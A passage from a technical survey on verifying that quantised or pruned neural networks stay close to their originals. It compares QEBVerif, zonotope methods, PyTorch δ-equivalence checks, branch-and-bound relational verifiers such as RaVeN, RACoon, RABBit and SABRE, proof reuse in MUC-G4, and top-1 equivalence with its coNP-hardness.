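This pass bounds the output difference between −0.245 and 0.118 at radius 3. The error of 0.067 is for radius 1, so we can't use it to judge how tight that interval is. Running both networks on all 49 integer inputs at radius 3 gives errors from −0.152 to 0.002, with the largest at (6, 8).

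| Method, radius 3 | Copy's output minus original's | Limit on the error's size |
|---|---|---|
| All 49 inputs | −0.152 to 0.002 | 0.152 |
| Subtracting output ranges | −0.264 to 0.330 | 0.330 |
| QEBVerif, interval variant | −0.245 to 0.118 | 0.245 |
| QEBVerif, symbolic variant | −0.197 to 0.205 | 0.205 |

### The symbolic variant

The symbolic variant bounds every neuron in both networks between two linear expressions in the inputs. For the quantised copy, it allows for rounding by moving the lower expression down and the upper one up by half a quantisation step, then relaxes the ReLU and then the upper clamp. To bound a difference from above, it subtracts the original's lower expression from the copy's upper one. Since both expressions depend on the same inputs, most of the input terms cancel before the method substitutes any numbers.

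In the small network, this narrows the interval for the first hidden neuron's difference from a width of 0.3275 to 0.275. Rounding accounts for 0.25 of the remaining width, so the method has removed most of the avoidable looseness. The final interval is wider than the interval variant's, but the method proves a smaller ε because its interval is more nearly centred on zero.

The symbolic variant also relaxes each network's activations separately. It computes the output range by subtracting the two networks' expressions, so relaxation errors in one network don't cancel those in the other. This final subtraction doesn't use the difference ranges of the hidden neurons, which are useful only in the exact stage.

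### Results on ACAS Xu and MNIST

Zhang and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network around five input points, with five error limits from 0.05 to 0.4, which gives 25 tasks for each radius. The radius is measured in steps of the 8-bit input, and the property covers only the output for the class the original network predicts. The table shows how many tasks each method proved. Some of the unproved bounds may be false, since nobody knows how many of the 25 hold.

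| Bits | Method | Radius 3 | 6 | 13 | 19 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Subtraction | 15 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Symbolic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Subtraction | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Symbolic | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | Subtraction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Symbolic | 24 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | Subtraction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Symbolic | 25 | 22 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

At 8 bits and radius 3, the symbolic variant proved 24 tasks, with an average error range width of 0.01, while subtraction proved none, with an average width of 3.57. Part of this gap comes from the choice of baseline, which analyses the copy with plain intervals and so does not capture how its hidden values depend on the input. The interval variant of QEBVerif, which passes difference intervals from layer to layer, proved the same number of ACAS Xu tasks as subtraction at every radius and bit width.

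At 4 bits the order reverses, with 15 tasks for subtraction and none for the symbolic variant. According to Zhang and colleagues, the half-step that the symbolic variant adds at each neuron is large on such a coarse grid, and it grows through the six hidden layers. Subtraction also improves as the grid gets coarser. Its average width at radius 3 was 0.70 with 4 bits and 3.67 with 10. This is probably because plain interval analysis rounds the two ends of a range exactly, so if both round to zero, the neuron's value is known to be zero and adds no uncertainty.

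Every variant does poorly on larger input regions. Of the 16 regions from the standard ACAS Xu properties, the first stage proved tasks in only one. On these larger regions, the computed ranges of the original's hidden neurons become very wide, while clamping keeps the copy's hidden values below 4. The difference ranges are therefore wide mostly because the bounds on the original are loose.

For MNIST, the tests used 30 images and error limits from 1 to 8, which makes 150 tasks for each pair of networks. The table gives the number of tasks proved at radius 3.

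| Hidden layers | Subtraction, 8 bits | Interval, 8 bits | Symbolic, 8 bits | Symbolic, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 neurons | 64 | 135 | 136 | 88 |
| 2 × 100 | 0 | 66 | 108 | 49 |
| 3 × 100 | 0 | 0 | 86 | 1 |
| 2 × 512 | 1 | 50 | 128 | 35 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 1 |

Depth reduces the number of proofs more than width does. The network with two layers of 512 neurons is much easier to verify than the one with three layers of 100. These networks show no reversal at 4 bits, perhaps because they have at most four hidden layers and their weights have one more fractional bit than the ACAS Xu weights.

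The interval variant sometimes proves more tasks than the symbolic one. On the network with one hidden layer at 8 bits, it proved 126 tasks at radius 6, compared with 105 for the symbolic variant, and 102 at radius 10, compared with 71. On the largest network, neither variant proved any tasks at these radii.

### The exact stage

When the first stage can't prove the bound, QEBVerif turns the question into a *mixed-integer linear program*, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. An integer variable represents each rounded value, and a yes/no variable records which side of a ReLU or clamp a neuron is on. One more yes/no variable is enough to express the absolute value of the output difference D, because |D| = 2η − D, where η = max(D, 0). The solver then looks for a permitted input where |D| ≥ ε. Any such input is a counterexample, and if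 none exists, the bound is proved.

The first stage is still useful here because its ranges for individual neurons show which ones are stable and so need no yes/no variable. Its ranges for the hidden differences can serve as extra constraints. These are redundant in principle, since the program already describes both networks exactly, but they can help the solver rule out cases earlier.

Zhang and colleagues ran the full procedure on 2,700 tasks, with an hour and up to 24 processor threads for each, leaving out the largest MNIST network and the two largest ACAS Xu radii. The symbolic first stage alone settled 60.19% of the tasks. Adding the exact program raised this to 85.67%, and adding the hidden differences settled 79 more tasks, for a total of 88.59%. The extra constraints slowed the solver on some tasks, they suspect because of its internal heuristics. About 300 tasks remained open.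 The method is complete in theory, but an hour was often not enough even for networks of moderate size.

### One abstraction for rounding and clamping

Debbas and colleagues treat rounding and clamping as a single step. Their method encloses the resulting staircase function in a band between two parallel lines, so it needs only one new zonotope symbol per neuron.

For example, measure a neuron's sum s in hidden-value steps and let it range from −1.5 to 2.2, with the upper limit far away. After rounding and clamping, the value y is 0, 1 or 2. The joint band is

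⅔(s − 0.5) ≤ y ≤ ⅔(s + 1.5)

and is 1.33 high. Adding a rounding error first and then relaxing the ReLU gives a band at least 1.5 high and needs two symbols. Debbas and colleagues prove that the joint band is the narrowest possible in each of the six cases. If the whole range of s rounds to one value, the step adds no error at all.

A band still contains impossible values, such as negative outputs. *Constrained zonotopes* remove some of them with linear inequalities on the symbols. Each unstable ReLU adds y ≥ 0 and y ≥ s, and each unstable rounding step adds bounds at the lowest and highest values it can reach. Computing the final range requires two linear programs per output. If a program takes longer than two seconds, the method uses the plain zonotope's bound, which is looser but still sound. A fuller version uses up to four inequalities per rounding step to describe the smallest convex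 set around each staircase, but it narrowed the output ranges by less than 0.6% and took much longer.

Their comparison with QEBVerif uses ten ACAS Xu networks, three bit widths (6, 8 and 10) and five radii, for a total of 150 runs around one input point. The table gives the average width of the error range over all five outputs.

| Method | Radius 3 | 6 | 13 | 19 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
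| Plain zonotopes | 2.3 | 7.7 | 175 | 512 | 1,108 |
| Constrained zonotopes | 1.4 | 4.7 | 112 | 327 | 706 |
| QEBVerif, symbolic | 8.5 | 14.9 | 74 | 194 | 435 |

Plain zonotopes took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average. The average time rose from 94 to 691 milliseconds for constrained zonotopes and from 422 to 660 milliseconds for QEBVerif between the smallest radius and the largest.

The advantage of constrained zonotopes at small radii comes mainly from the coarsest grid. At radius 6, they gave an average width of 5.1 with 6 bits, against 34.3 for QEBVerif. With 8 bits the widths were 5.1 for constrained zonotopes and 7.6 for QEBVerif, and with 10 bits QEBVerif was slightly tighter, at 2.8 against 3.7. This fits the reversal that Zhang and colleagues saw at 4 bits, where the symbolic variant also did worse than a separate analysis of the two networks. A user could run both methods and keep the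 narrower range, since both are sound and together they take little more than a second. At the larger radii, though, neither range is narrow enough to be very useful.

### Does sharing the input variables help?

The zonotope method ignores the link between the inputs by giving the original and the copy separate input symbols, as if their inputs varied independently within their boxes. Debbas and colleagues also tried the plain zonotope method with shared symbols, and the average width was 361.18, compared with 361.11 for separate symbols.

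One explanation is that relaxation error makes up nearly all of the width, because the two networks' separate relaxation symbols can't cancel even when the input symbols do.

The two-neuron example from difference tracking shows how this happens. If both networks receive the same input and have exact hidden values, zonotopes give these ranges for the original's output minus the copy's:

| Analysis | Range of the output difference |
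|---|---|
| Separate relaxations, independent inputs | −0.9 to 1.025 |
| Separate relaxations, shared input | −0.65 to 0.775 |
| Tracking the difference | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| True range | 0 to 0.15 |

Sharing the input narrows the range by a quarter, but the four relaxation symbols still contribute ±0.6875 of the remaining ±0.7125. A network with six hidden layers instead of one has many more relaxation symbols, so sharing the input could well have a negligible effect.

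Other results from the same study support this. The inequalities that turn plain zonotopes into constrained ones tighten only the relaxations, yet they reduced the average width by 36%, from 361 to 230. At radius 19, the zonotope widths varied by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although the hidden grid is 16 times finer with 10 bits, so quantisation error can't be a large part of the width there. VeryDiff's results on MNIST are also consistent with this, since the tool lost most of its proofs without difference tracking even though the networks still shared their input symbols.

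The comparison of shared and independent symbols does not isolate the effect of sharing, because the two versions also handle input rounding differently. The independent version rounds the corners of the input box exactly, while the shared version encloses the rounded input in a band, which adds error. One of the five inputs is centred on −0.5, the lowest value in the 8-bit format, so half of its range is clamped to that value and the band is particularly loose. Any gain from sharing may have offset this added error.

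Small regions also barely affect the average, because radii 3 and 6 account for only about half a percent of the summed widths. The independent version was tighter at those radii, although a shared input should help most in small regions, where few neurons are unstable. A better test would use the same enclosure of the rounded input in both versions and report each radius separately.

The evidence thus supports the explanation for large regions but doesn't settle it for small ones. It also suggests that QEBVerif is tighter at large radii because of how it relaxes individual activations, since its two bounding lines don't have to be parallel. Its symbolic variant also shares the inputs, but that is a less likely reason because sharing made almost no difference to zonotopes at those radii.

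### δ-equivalence for networks quantised with PyTorch

QEBVerif's number formats are simpler than those in common software, which allows grid spacings that are not powers of two. *Parallel Verification for δ-Equivalence of Neural Network Quantization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore verifies networks quantised with the standard settings of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. PyTorch stores a real number v as the integer round(v/s + z), where s is a scale and z is the integer that represents zero. Each layer has its own scales and zero points, which PyTorch sets using training data.

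Two networks are *locally δ-equivalent* around an input x* if

‖f1(x) − f2(x)‖∞ < δ for every x within r of x*

where the double bars stand for the largest difference in any output. This is ε-equivalence with a particular way of measuring size, but here f2 includes the rounding of its own input. The property covers all real inputs in the region and every output, while QEBVerif covers integer inputs and the predicted class. The networks are *globally δ-equivalent* if r is large enough to include every possible input.

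An integer variable k represents each rounded input coordinate in the exact program:

x/s + z − k ≤ 0.5  k − (x/s + z) ≤ 0.5 − κ

Here κ is a tiny positive number used to approximate a strict inequality. Because k must be an integer, these two limits determine it exactly, whereas quadratic constraints on the rounding error allow a continuous range of values. However, no k satisfies both limits in a gap of width κ just above each rounding threshold, so strictly speaking a proof doesn't cover inputs that fall there.

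Huang and colleagues split the program across 336 processors to solve it. With ten outputs, they start with 20 smaller problems. For each output, one problem tests whether it can rise by δ and another tests whether it can fall by δ. If a problem takes too long, they split it again, into up to 14 ranges for the value of the copy's output. The solver also keeps working on the unsplit problem, because it sometimes solves that problem soon after the split.

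The experiments used four small MNIST networks, two fully connected and two convolutional, and 100 test images. For the fully connected networks, the table shows how many images were still undecided after 30 minutes each. The radius is in grey levels.

| Hidden layers | Radius | δ = 1.7 | δ = 1.9 | δ = 2.1 | δ = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 neurons | 4 | 36 | 61 | 25 | 6 |
| 1 × 100 | 8 | 27 | 82 | 79 | 73 |
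| 1 × 100 | 12 | 27 | 93 | 98 | 100 |
| 2 × 100 | 4 | 35 | 62 | 73 | 92 |
| 2 × 100 | 8 | 23 | 52 | 81 | 91 |
| 2 × 100 | 12 | 23 | 52 | 88 | 97 |

Huang and colleagues made these problems hard by choosing values of δ close to the largest difference that actually occurs. Problems with δ further from that difference are much easier. For the network with one hidden layer, the method found counterexamples for all 100 images at δ = 1 and proved all 100 at δ = 3 and radius 4, in well under a minute per image on average. Splitting on outputs was clearly better in the first row of the table than splitting on the states of ReLUs, which left 100, 85, 46 and 16 images undecided with the same number of processors.

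They also ran a modified QEBVerif on a network with two layers of 100 neurons. At radius 4, it left 85 images undecided for δ = 1.7 and 62 for δ = 2.3, compared with 35 and 92 for their own method. We can't rank the tools from these results, because they were run on networks with different weights, input scaling and quantisation, so the same δ was not equally hard for both.

Global equivalence failed by a wide margin. For three of the four networks, the solver found an input on which some output differed by at least 20. For the network with two hidden layers, it found a difference of at least 1.7 but reached no answer for larger differences. But near the 100 test images, on all inputs within four grey levels, the outputs of the network with one hidden layer stayed within 3 of its copy's.

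Huang and colleagues conclude that PyTorch's choice of scales preserves the network's behaviour near the data but not elsewhere. Clamping is a plausible cause, since an unusual image can produce hidden values far outside the range PyTorch used to set the scales. The change in behaviour may not matter for software that reads scanned forms, because most possible inputs look nothing like digits, but it does matter if an attacker can choose the image or a faulty sensor can produce an arbitrary one.

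## Tightening a bound that is too loose

When a relaxation fails to prove a bound, the bound may still be true. *Branch and bound* looks for either a proof or a counterexample by splitting the problem into cases that are easier to bound:

1. Bound the output difference in the current case with a fast relaxation.
2. If the result is within the required limit, close the case.
3. If not, take the inputs at which the relaxation reaches its worst value and run the networks on them. If the real outputs differ by more than the limit, stop, because this is a true counterexample.
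4. Otherwise, split the case in two and treat each half in the same way.

The bound holds once no case remains open. Since n splits can produce 2ⁿ cases, the choice of what to split matters a great deal. QEBVerif's exact stage leaves that choice to a general solver, while the methods below make it themselves.

### Two runs of one network

Most research on this question concerns two or more runs of the same network. The runs share weights, so there is no weight error and only the input difference propagates from layer to layer. This is also the case in LipSDP.

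The standard property here is *global robustness*. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, define it for one output of a network f and a box of inputs. The network is (ε, δ)-globally robust if

|f(x1) − f(x2)| ≤ δ for all x1 and x2 in the box whose coordinates each differ by at most ε

In this notation, ε limits the difference between the inputs and δ limits the difference between the outputs, while in ε-equivalence ε limits the output difference. Local robustness, the more common property, fixes one of the two inputs, while global robustness lets both vary. A proof of global robustness therefore bounds the output difference between two copies of the same network whose inputs differ by at most ε.

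### Three things to split

Splitting the **input region**, as VeryDiff does, makes more neurons stable but works best when few coordinates vary. *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Xu and Singh, 2024) uses input splitting to verify monotonicity, which requires, for example, that adding rooms to a house never lowers its predicted price. Only one coordinate varies in that problem, so the method could split the region ten times and still finish faster than an earlier specialised tool.

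Splitting on the **sign of one neuron's sum** makes that neuron's ReLU linear in each case, but splitting on the **sign of a difference neuron** leaves both ReLUs unstable and tightens the relaxation of their difference. Let d be the difference before the ReLU and e the difference after it, and suppose d ranges from −1 to 1. The two lines from difference tracking then enclose a region of area 2 in the plane of d and e.

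| Split | Limits on e in each case | Area in each case |
|---|---|---|
| None | between the two lines | 2 |
| Sign of s1 | the upper limit becomes d or 0; the lower line stays | 1 |
| Sign of d | 0 to d, or d to 0 | ½ |
| Signs of s1 and s2 | e is a linear function of the sums | none needed |

Splitting on s1 improves only the upper limit on e, splitting on s2 improves only the lower limit, and splitting on d improves both. Splitting on both s1 and s2 removes all the relaxation error at this neuron, but it requires four cases instead of two.

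A small network shows the difference. Let it have two inputs a and b, each in [−1, 1], and compute ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b). Each input may change by at most 0.1 between the runs. If p and q are the changes in a and b, the differences before the ReLUs are p + q and p − q, both between −0.2 and 0.2. The straight lines give

output difference ≤ ½(p + q) + 0.1 + ½(p − q) + 0.1 = p + 0.2 ≤ 0.3

and, by symmetry, a lower limit of −0.3. Splitting on the signs of both difference neurons gives four cases. If both are positive, the output difference is at most (p + q) + (p − q) = 2p ≤ 0.2. If only one is positive, it alone can raise the output, again by at most 0.2. The lower limit improves to −0.2 in the same way, and these limits are exact.

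Splitting on the signs of the two neurons in the first run also takes four cases and lowers the upper limit to 0.2, but the lower limit stays at −0.3 until the method splits the second run's neurons as well.

### Perturbations shared by many inputs

Three methods from 2024 provide the techniques for handling several runs. They were tested mainly on the shared-perturbation link, in which an attacker adds the same change to every image in a set. The task is to prove that at least a certain share of the images is still classified correctly.

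**RaVeN**, a tool by Banerjee and colleagues, keeps linear bounds on the values of matching neurons in every pair of runs and on the difference between those values. It then puts the bounds from every layer and run into one mixed-integer linear program. Integer variables appear only at the output, where they count misclassified images, so their number doesn't grow with the size of the network.

Their worked example is a network with inputs i1 and i2 that computes

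o = ReLU(i1 − i2) − ReLU(−2·i1 + i2)

The network classifies the input (14, 11) correctly when o ≥ 0 and (11, 14) correctly when o ≤ 0. An attacker may change each coordinate by up to 6. Adding (−6, 6) breaks the first classification and adding (6, −6) breaks the second, but no single change breaks both. To prove this, a method must show that the larger of the two margins never falls below zero.

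| What the analysis links | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Nothing; each run analysed alone | −13.25 for one run, −31.44 for the other |
| The inputs | −5.306 |
| The inputs, with constraints at every layer | −1.564 |
| The same, plus difference constraints | 0 |

Only the last analysis succeeds, and the gain also appears on a real network. Banerjee and colleagues tested a small CIFAR-10 classifier, which sorts colour photographs into ten classes, on sets of five images whose colour values could change by 8/255. RaVeN guaranteed an average accuracy of 37%, compared with 15% when they removed the difference constraints.

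Branching within each run doesn't replace these constraints. On the same task, α,β-CROWN guaranteed 16% and MNBaB, another branch-and-bound verifier, guaranteed 25%, although both took longer. They treat each image separately, so they have to count an image as a failure if any perturbation causes it to be misclassified, even if the other images are still classified correctly under that perturbation.

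*Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) introduced **RACoon**, which chooses the relaxations of all runs together. For an unstable ReLU, the line αs is a valid lower bound for every slope α between 0 and 1. Single-network tools such as α-CROWN adjust these slopes to tighten the bound for one run, but the best slopes for one run may be poor for the joint problem.

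Suppose that the relaxation of run i gives a linear lower bound cᵢ + gᵢ·p on the classification margin, where p is the shared perturbation. RACoon takes a weighted average of these bounds, with non-negative weights λᵢ that sum to 1. If the average is never negative, at least one margin is non-negative for every p, so no perturbation breaks all the images. When each coordinate of p is at most ε in size, the smallest value of the average is

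Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ − ε·Σⱼ |Σᵢ λᵢgᵢⱼ|

where gᵢⱼ is the jth entry of gᵢ. The absolute value surrounds the sum over runs, so opposite slopes cancel. For example, let the two margins be at least 0.5 + 10p and 0.5 − 10p, with p between −0.1 and 0.1. Each bound can fall to −0.5, but their average is always 0.5. RACoon adjusts the weights and all the ReLU slopes together by gradient ascent. It can stop at any point, because every choice of slopes and weights gives a valid bound.

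Banerjee and Singh compared RACoon with an earlier method that links only the inputs. On sets of 20 MNIST images, RACoon raised the guaranteed accuracy by 5 to 16.5 percentage points, depending on the network. On sets of ten CIFAR-10 images, it raised it by 3 to 22 points, with the largest gain from 17% to 39%. The CIFAR-10 gains were smallest for a network with standard training and one trained against attacks, and largest for networks trained to have tight interval bounds. Joint refinement thus depends on starting with reasonably good relaxations.

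**RABBit** adds branching. Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, combine two strategies:

- *Strong bounding* splits on neurons from all the runs and repeats RACoon's joint refinement in every case.
- *Strong branching* uses joint refinement once, to fix the slopes of a few linear bounds. It then branches within each run separately to improve the constant terms.

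Strong bounding gives tighter bounds per case but explores each run less deeply. Its cases are combinations of splits in different runs, so 10,000 cases spread evenly over four runs divide each run into only about ten parts. Branching on each run separately allows 2,500 cases per run. RABBit passes the results of both strategies to a final mixed-integer program, and Suresh and colleagues report that this combination outperforms either strategy alone.

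### SABRE: splitting difference neurons

RABBit splits only on individual neurons, while SABRE, the method of Fukuda and colleagues, splits only on difference neurons. SABRE first runs RaVeN on the whole problem. If that fails, it solves linear programs that contain the layer equations and relaxations for each run, the corresponding constraints for the differences, and the signs fixed so far. Each branch of a split adds one linear constraint on the chosen difference d, either d ≥ 0 or d ≤ 0.

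Solving a linear program for every split would take too long, so SABRE estimates each split's benefit from the *dual* of the program. The dual expresses the bound as a sum of terms for the individual neurons and the inputs. A relaxed difference neuron contributes the constant term of its bounding line, multiplied by a number that measures how strongly the output depends on the neuron. Fixing the neuron's sign removes that constant. SABRE adds up the expected changes for each candidate split and picks the split with the highest total. One backward pass through the network computes all of these numbers, after which evaluating each candidate takes constant time.

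The estimate can be misleading because it leaves out how fixing a neuron's sign affects the input terms. In the example with inputs a and b, each bounding line has a constant of 0.1. Fixing one difference neuron as positive removes its constant but doubles the slope of its line. The output bound stays at 0.3 until the sign of the other difference neuron is fixed too.

Fukuda and colleagues illustrate their choice with a tiny network. Splitting on one neuron in the first layer bounds the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on the matching difference neuron gives −0.067 to 0.15. Swapping the two runs reverses the sign of the difference, so the narrower range probably describes only one of the two cases. Both ranges still allow a difference of 0.15, so the example doesn't establish a smaller δ.

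The experiments are more persuasive. They cover 817 global-robustness problems on ACAS Xu, two MNIST networks, a CIFAR-10 network and a network for GTSRB traffic-sign images. The image-network problems are global only in a limited sense, since both inputs lie within 12/256 of one chosen image. Time limits ranged from seven minutes for ACAS Xu to two hours for the hardest photographs.

The table shows how many problems RaVeN solved and how many more each branching method solved. Two of these methods split individual neurons. One chooses them by scores for single runs, and the other uses SABRE's dual. Another method splits difference neurons at random.

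| Networks | Problems | RaVeN | Neurons, single-run scores | Neurons, dual scores | Differences, random | SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | +12 | +9 | +44 | +67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | +23 | +27 | +44 | +54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | +6 | +8 | +11 | +27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | +28 | +31 | +8 | +23 |
| GTSRB | 117 | 9 | +24 | +23 | +9 | +33 |
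| Total | 817 | 115 | +93 | +98 | +116 | +204 |

SABRE added about twice as many solutions as either method that splits neurons. On ACAS Xu and both MNIST networks, even random difference splits beat carefully chosen neuron splits. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, choosing difference splits at random did badly, so the dual estimate was essential there. The comparison doesn't show whether SABRE is better than RABBit, because the neuron-splitting methods use RABBit's kind of split but not its joint refinement.

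CIFAR-10 is the exception, and the size of the input difference explains much of it:

| Largest input difference | Neurons, single-run scores | Neurons, dual scores | SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| 2/256 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| 3/256 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Fukuda and colleagues point out that smaller input differences narrow the difference ranges, leaving less for a difference split to remove, but the relaxation error of an individual ReLU depends on the whole input box and doesn't shrink with ε. They also found that the CIFAR-10 network has far more unstable neurons than the other image networks, so each difference split improves only a small part of the relaxation.

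Truncating a pixel to eight bits changes it by less than 1/256, so splitting neurons may be the better first attempt for a photograph classifier with quantised inputs. But a quantised copy of the network also has weight errors, which widen the difference ranges.

Another test varied how many input coordinates could differ between the runs, with 45 problems per setting. When an eighth of the coordinates could differ, SABRE solved 41 problems and the better neuron-splitting method solved 40. When all of them could differ, SABRE solved 24 and the neuron-splitting method solved 17.

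### Why difference splitting is incomplete

SABRE can run out of useful splits before it proves a true bound. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always outputs x. If x lies in [−1, 1] and may differ by up to 0.1 between the runs, the outputs also differ by at most 0.1.

Let r = x1 − x2. The two difference neurons are r and −r, so one split fixes both signs. When r ≥ 0, the first ReLU's difference lies between 0 and r and the second's between −r and 0. Subtracting the second from the first gives an upper limit of 2r, which is at most 0.2. Similarly, the case r ≤ 0 gives a lower limit of −0.2. No difference neuron remains to split, and the constraints on the individual ReLUs are too loose to help. Splitting on the signs of x1 and x2 instead gives four cases in which every ReLU is linear, and the bound of 0.1 can be proved in each.

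A complete method could therefore start by splitting difference neurons and switch to individual neurons when progress stops. Fukuda and colleagues leave this combination to future work, mainly because it is unclear when to switch. They argue that a hard problem usually has more difference neurons than a solver can split within the time limit anyway. Even so, SABRE left 498 of the 817 problems unsolved.

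### From two runs to two networks

The relaxation of a ReLU difference depends only on the sums s1 and s2, not on the weights that produced them, so the three kinds of split work for two different networks with matching neurons. RACoon's weighted average works for them too, because it requires only a valid linear bound for each run, and the bounds could come from different networks.

The layer equations hold only when the two networks have equal weights, so an original and a copy with different weights need the full difference identity. This identity is also linear, so SABRE's linear programs could include it directly. It also fits RaVeN's format, since RaVeN's bounds on a difference may already contain the individual values. SABRE's dual would need extra terms for the weight and bias errors, which would change its scores.

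When both runs use the same network, swapping them turns any upper limit on the output difference into a lower limit. Two different networks lack this symmetry, so the method has to prove both limits.

If the copy also rounds or clamps its hidden values, e can lie outside the range from 0 to d, and the limits must allow for that.

Banerjee and colleagues list handling different networks as a future extension, as do Banerjee and Singh. The gains reported for RaVeN, RACoon and SABRE therefore come from identical networks, and how much of those gains would remain under a weight error is an open question.

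### Reusing the original network's proof

*MUC-G4* can also shorten the search for a compressed network by reusing a proof that often already exists for the original. Its result applies only to the compressed copy and does not bound the difference between the two networks' outputs.

When a combination of neuron states rules out a violation in the original network, MUC-G4 removes every state that the contradiction doesn't need, leaving a *minimal unsatisfiable core*. For example, if a violation is impossible whenever neuron 3 is inactive and neuron 7 is active, the solver can skip every case with those two states.

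MUC-G4 substitutes the copy's weights into each core and checks whether the core is still contradictory. If it is, the solver skips the same cases again; otherwise, it searches them as usual. An outdated core therefore adds time but can't produce a false proof.

| | Quantised ACAS Xu networks | Pruned MNIST networks |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs with most cores still valid | 94.2% kept at least 95% of their cores | 47.2% kept at least 80% |
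| Worst results | every proof kept at least 90% | 16.7% kept at most 20% |
| Average speedup over the same solver without reuse | 14.1 times | 9.2 times |
| Previously unresolved cases solved | 34.2% | 19.0% |

Quantisation changes each weight only slightly, but pruning removed a fifth of the connections in these tests. A neuron that loses an important connection can change state on many inputs. In three of the pruned cases, the old cores misdirected the search and made it much slower than a search from scratch.

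The quantised and pruned networks differ in task, size and the property to prove, which may account for some of the gap. A fair comparison would quantise and prune the same networks.

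## Whether the two networks make the same decision

An output-difference certificate limits how much the scores of a classifier and its copy can differ, but users usually care about which class scores highest. The copy is certain to choose the same class as the original if the original's *lead*, the gap between its two highest scores, is large enough compared with the certified difference.

### The 2τ rule

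Suppose a certificate proves that no output differs by more than τ between the two networks. In the worst case, the top class's score drops by τ and a rival's rises by τ, so the lead shrinks by at most 2τ. With τ = 0.5, a lead of 1.2 in one network is still at least 0.2 in the other, so both choose the same class. A lead of 0.9 may not be enough, because scores of 2.0 and 1.1 could become 1.5 and 1.6. The certificate doesn't rule out this change, but it doesn't show that it happens on any input.

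The rule applies to each permitted pair of linked inputs (x1, x2). If f1's lead at x1 is more than 2τ, f2 predicts the same class at x2.

The factor of 2 assumes a separate limit on each output. Li, Drummond and Duncan's semidefinite program instead bounds the Euclidean length of the whole output difference. If that length is at most ε, the lead shrinks by at most √2·ε, because two outputs can't both move by the full ε. With ε = 0.5, the loss is at most 0.71, so a lead of 0.9 survives after all. Bounding the change in the lead directly can be tighter still. For example, if every score rises by 0.5, τ is 0.5 but the lead doesn't change.

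### Transferring a robustness proof

A local robustness proof shows that a network assigns the same class to every input in a region around a given one. If the proof also shows that the original's lead is at least L throughout that region, and the bound τ holds throughout it too, then the copy's lead there is at least L − 2τ. The copy is therefore robust whenever L > 2τ, without separate verification.

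*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version for pruned networks. Ising solvers are special-purpose machines that search over yes/no variables, and pruning reduces the number of variables they need. The theorem transfers results from the pruned network to the original. If the pruned network's smallest lead in the region lies between L and U, the original's lies between L − 2τ and U + 2τ. The original is therefore robust if L > 2τ and not robust if U ≤ −2τ. The same argument works in the other direction because the limit on the difference is symmetric.

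The theorem also bounds the number of test images on which the original network is robust. If L > 2τ for 70 of 100 images and U ≤ −2τ for another 10, the original network is robust on at least 70 and at most 90.

For two networks that receive the same input, Li and colleagues give a formula for τ:

τ ≤ Σₗ ‖W2ᴸ‖ ⋯ ‖W2ˡ⁺¹‖ · ‖W1ˡ − W2ˡ‖ · Hˡ⁻¹

Here l runs over the L layers, ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of W, and Hˡ⁻¹ is an upper bound on the size of the values that enter layer l of the original. For the three-layer example from difference tracking, the formula gives the same bound, 0.7. Linked inputs add one more term, the largest input gap times the product of the norms of the copy's layers.

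The formula ignores cancellation between weights of opposite sign, so it can be very loose for deep networks. A bound from difference tracking can replace it. In their experiments, Li and colleagues tested their solver but not the transfer, so it is unclear how many robustness proofs would still hold in practice after the loss of 2τ.

### Top-1 equivalence

Two classifiers f1 and f2 are *top-1 equivalent* on a set X if they choose the same class for every x in X. If several classes tie for the highest score in f1, Teuber and colleagues' definition requires all of them to have the highest score in f2 too.

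Top-1 equivalence and ε-equivalence don't imply each other. If one network outputs scores of 0.51 and 0.49 and the other outputs 0.49 and 0.51, each score differs by only 0.02, but the networks choose different classes. Two networks that output 1 and 0 and 100 and 0 choose the same class, even though their scores are far apart. Teuber and colleagues got different verdicts for the two properties on some MNIST queries.

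Top-1 equivalence rarely holds on a large region. Pruning or rounding usually shifts the boundary between two classes a little, and the networks then disagree on inputs between the old boundary and the new one.

### Why exact answers are hard

Teuber and colleagues proved that top-1 equivalence, like ε-equivalence, is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Such a problem is coNP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast algorithm for every other problem in coNP.

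A list of which neurons are on and which are off can serve as a short proof that two networks are not top-1 equivalent. Fixing these states makes both networks linear, so linear programs can quickly find an input with those states on which the networks disagree, if one exists.

The proof of hardness starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem. Given a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", it asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. A ReLU network can evaluate the clauses, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

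- "not q" is 1 − q.
- "q1 or q2 or q3" is 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3).
- The sum of all n clauses reaches n only if every clause is true.

The network's inputs are real numbers, so the construction must also exclude values such as 0.5. It requires c − q + ReLU(2q − 1) > 0 for each input q between 0 and 1, where c is a small constant. This holds only if q is within c of 0 or 1. If c is below 1/(n + 3), these deviations can't make a false clause count as true.

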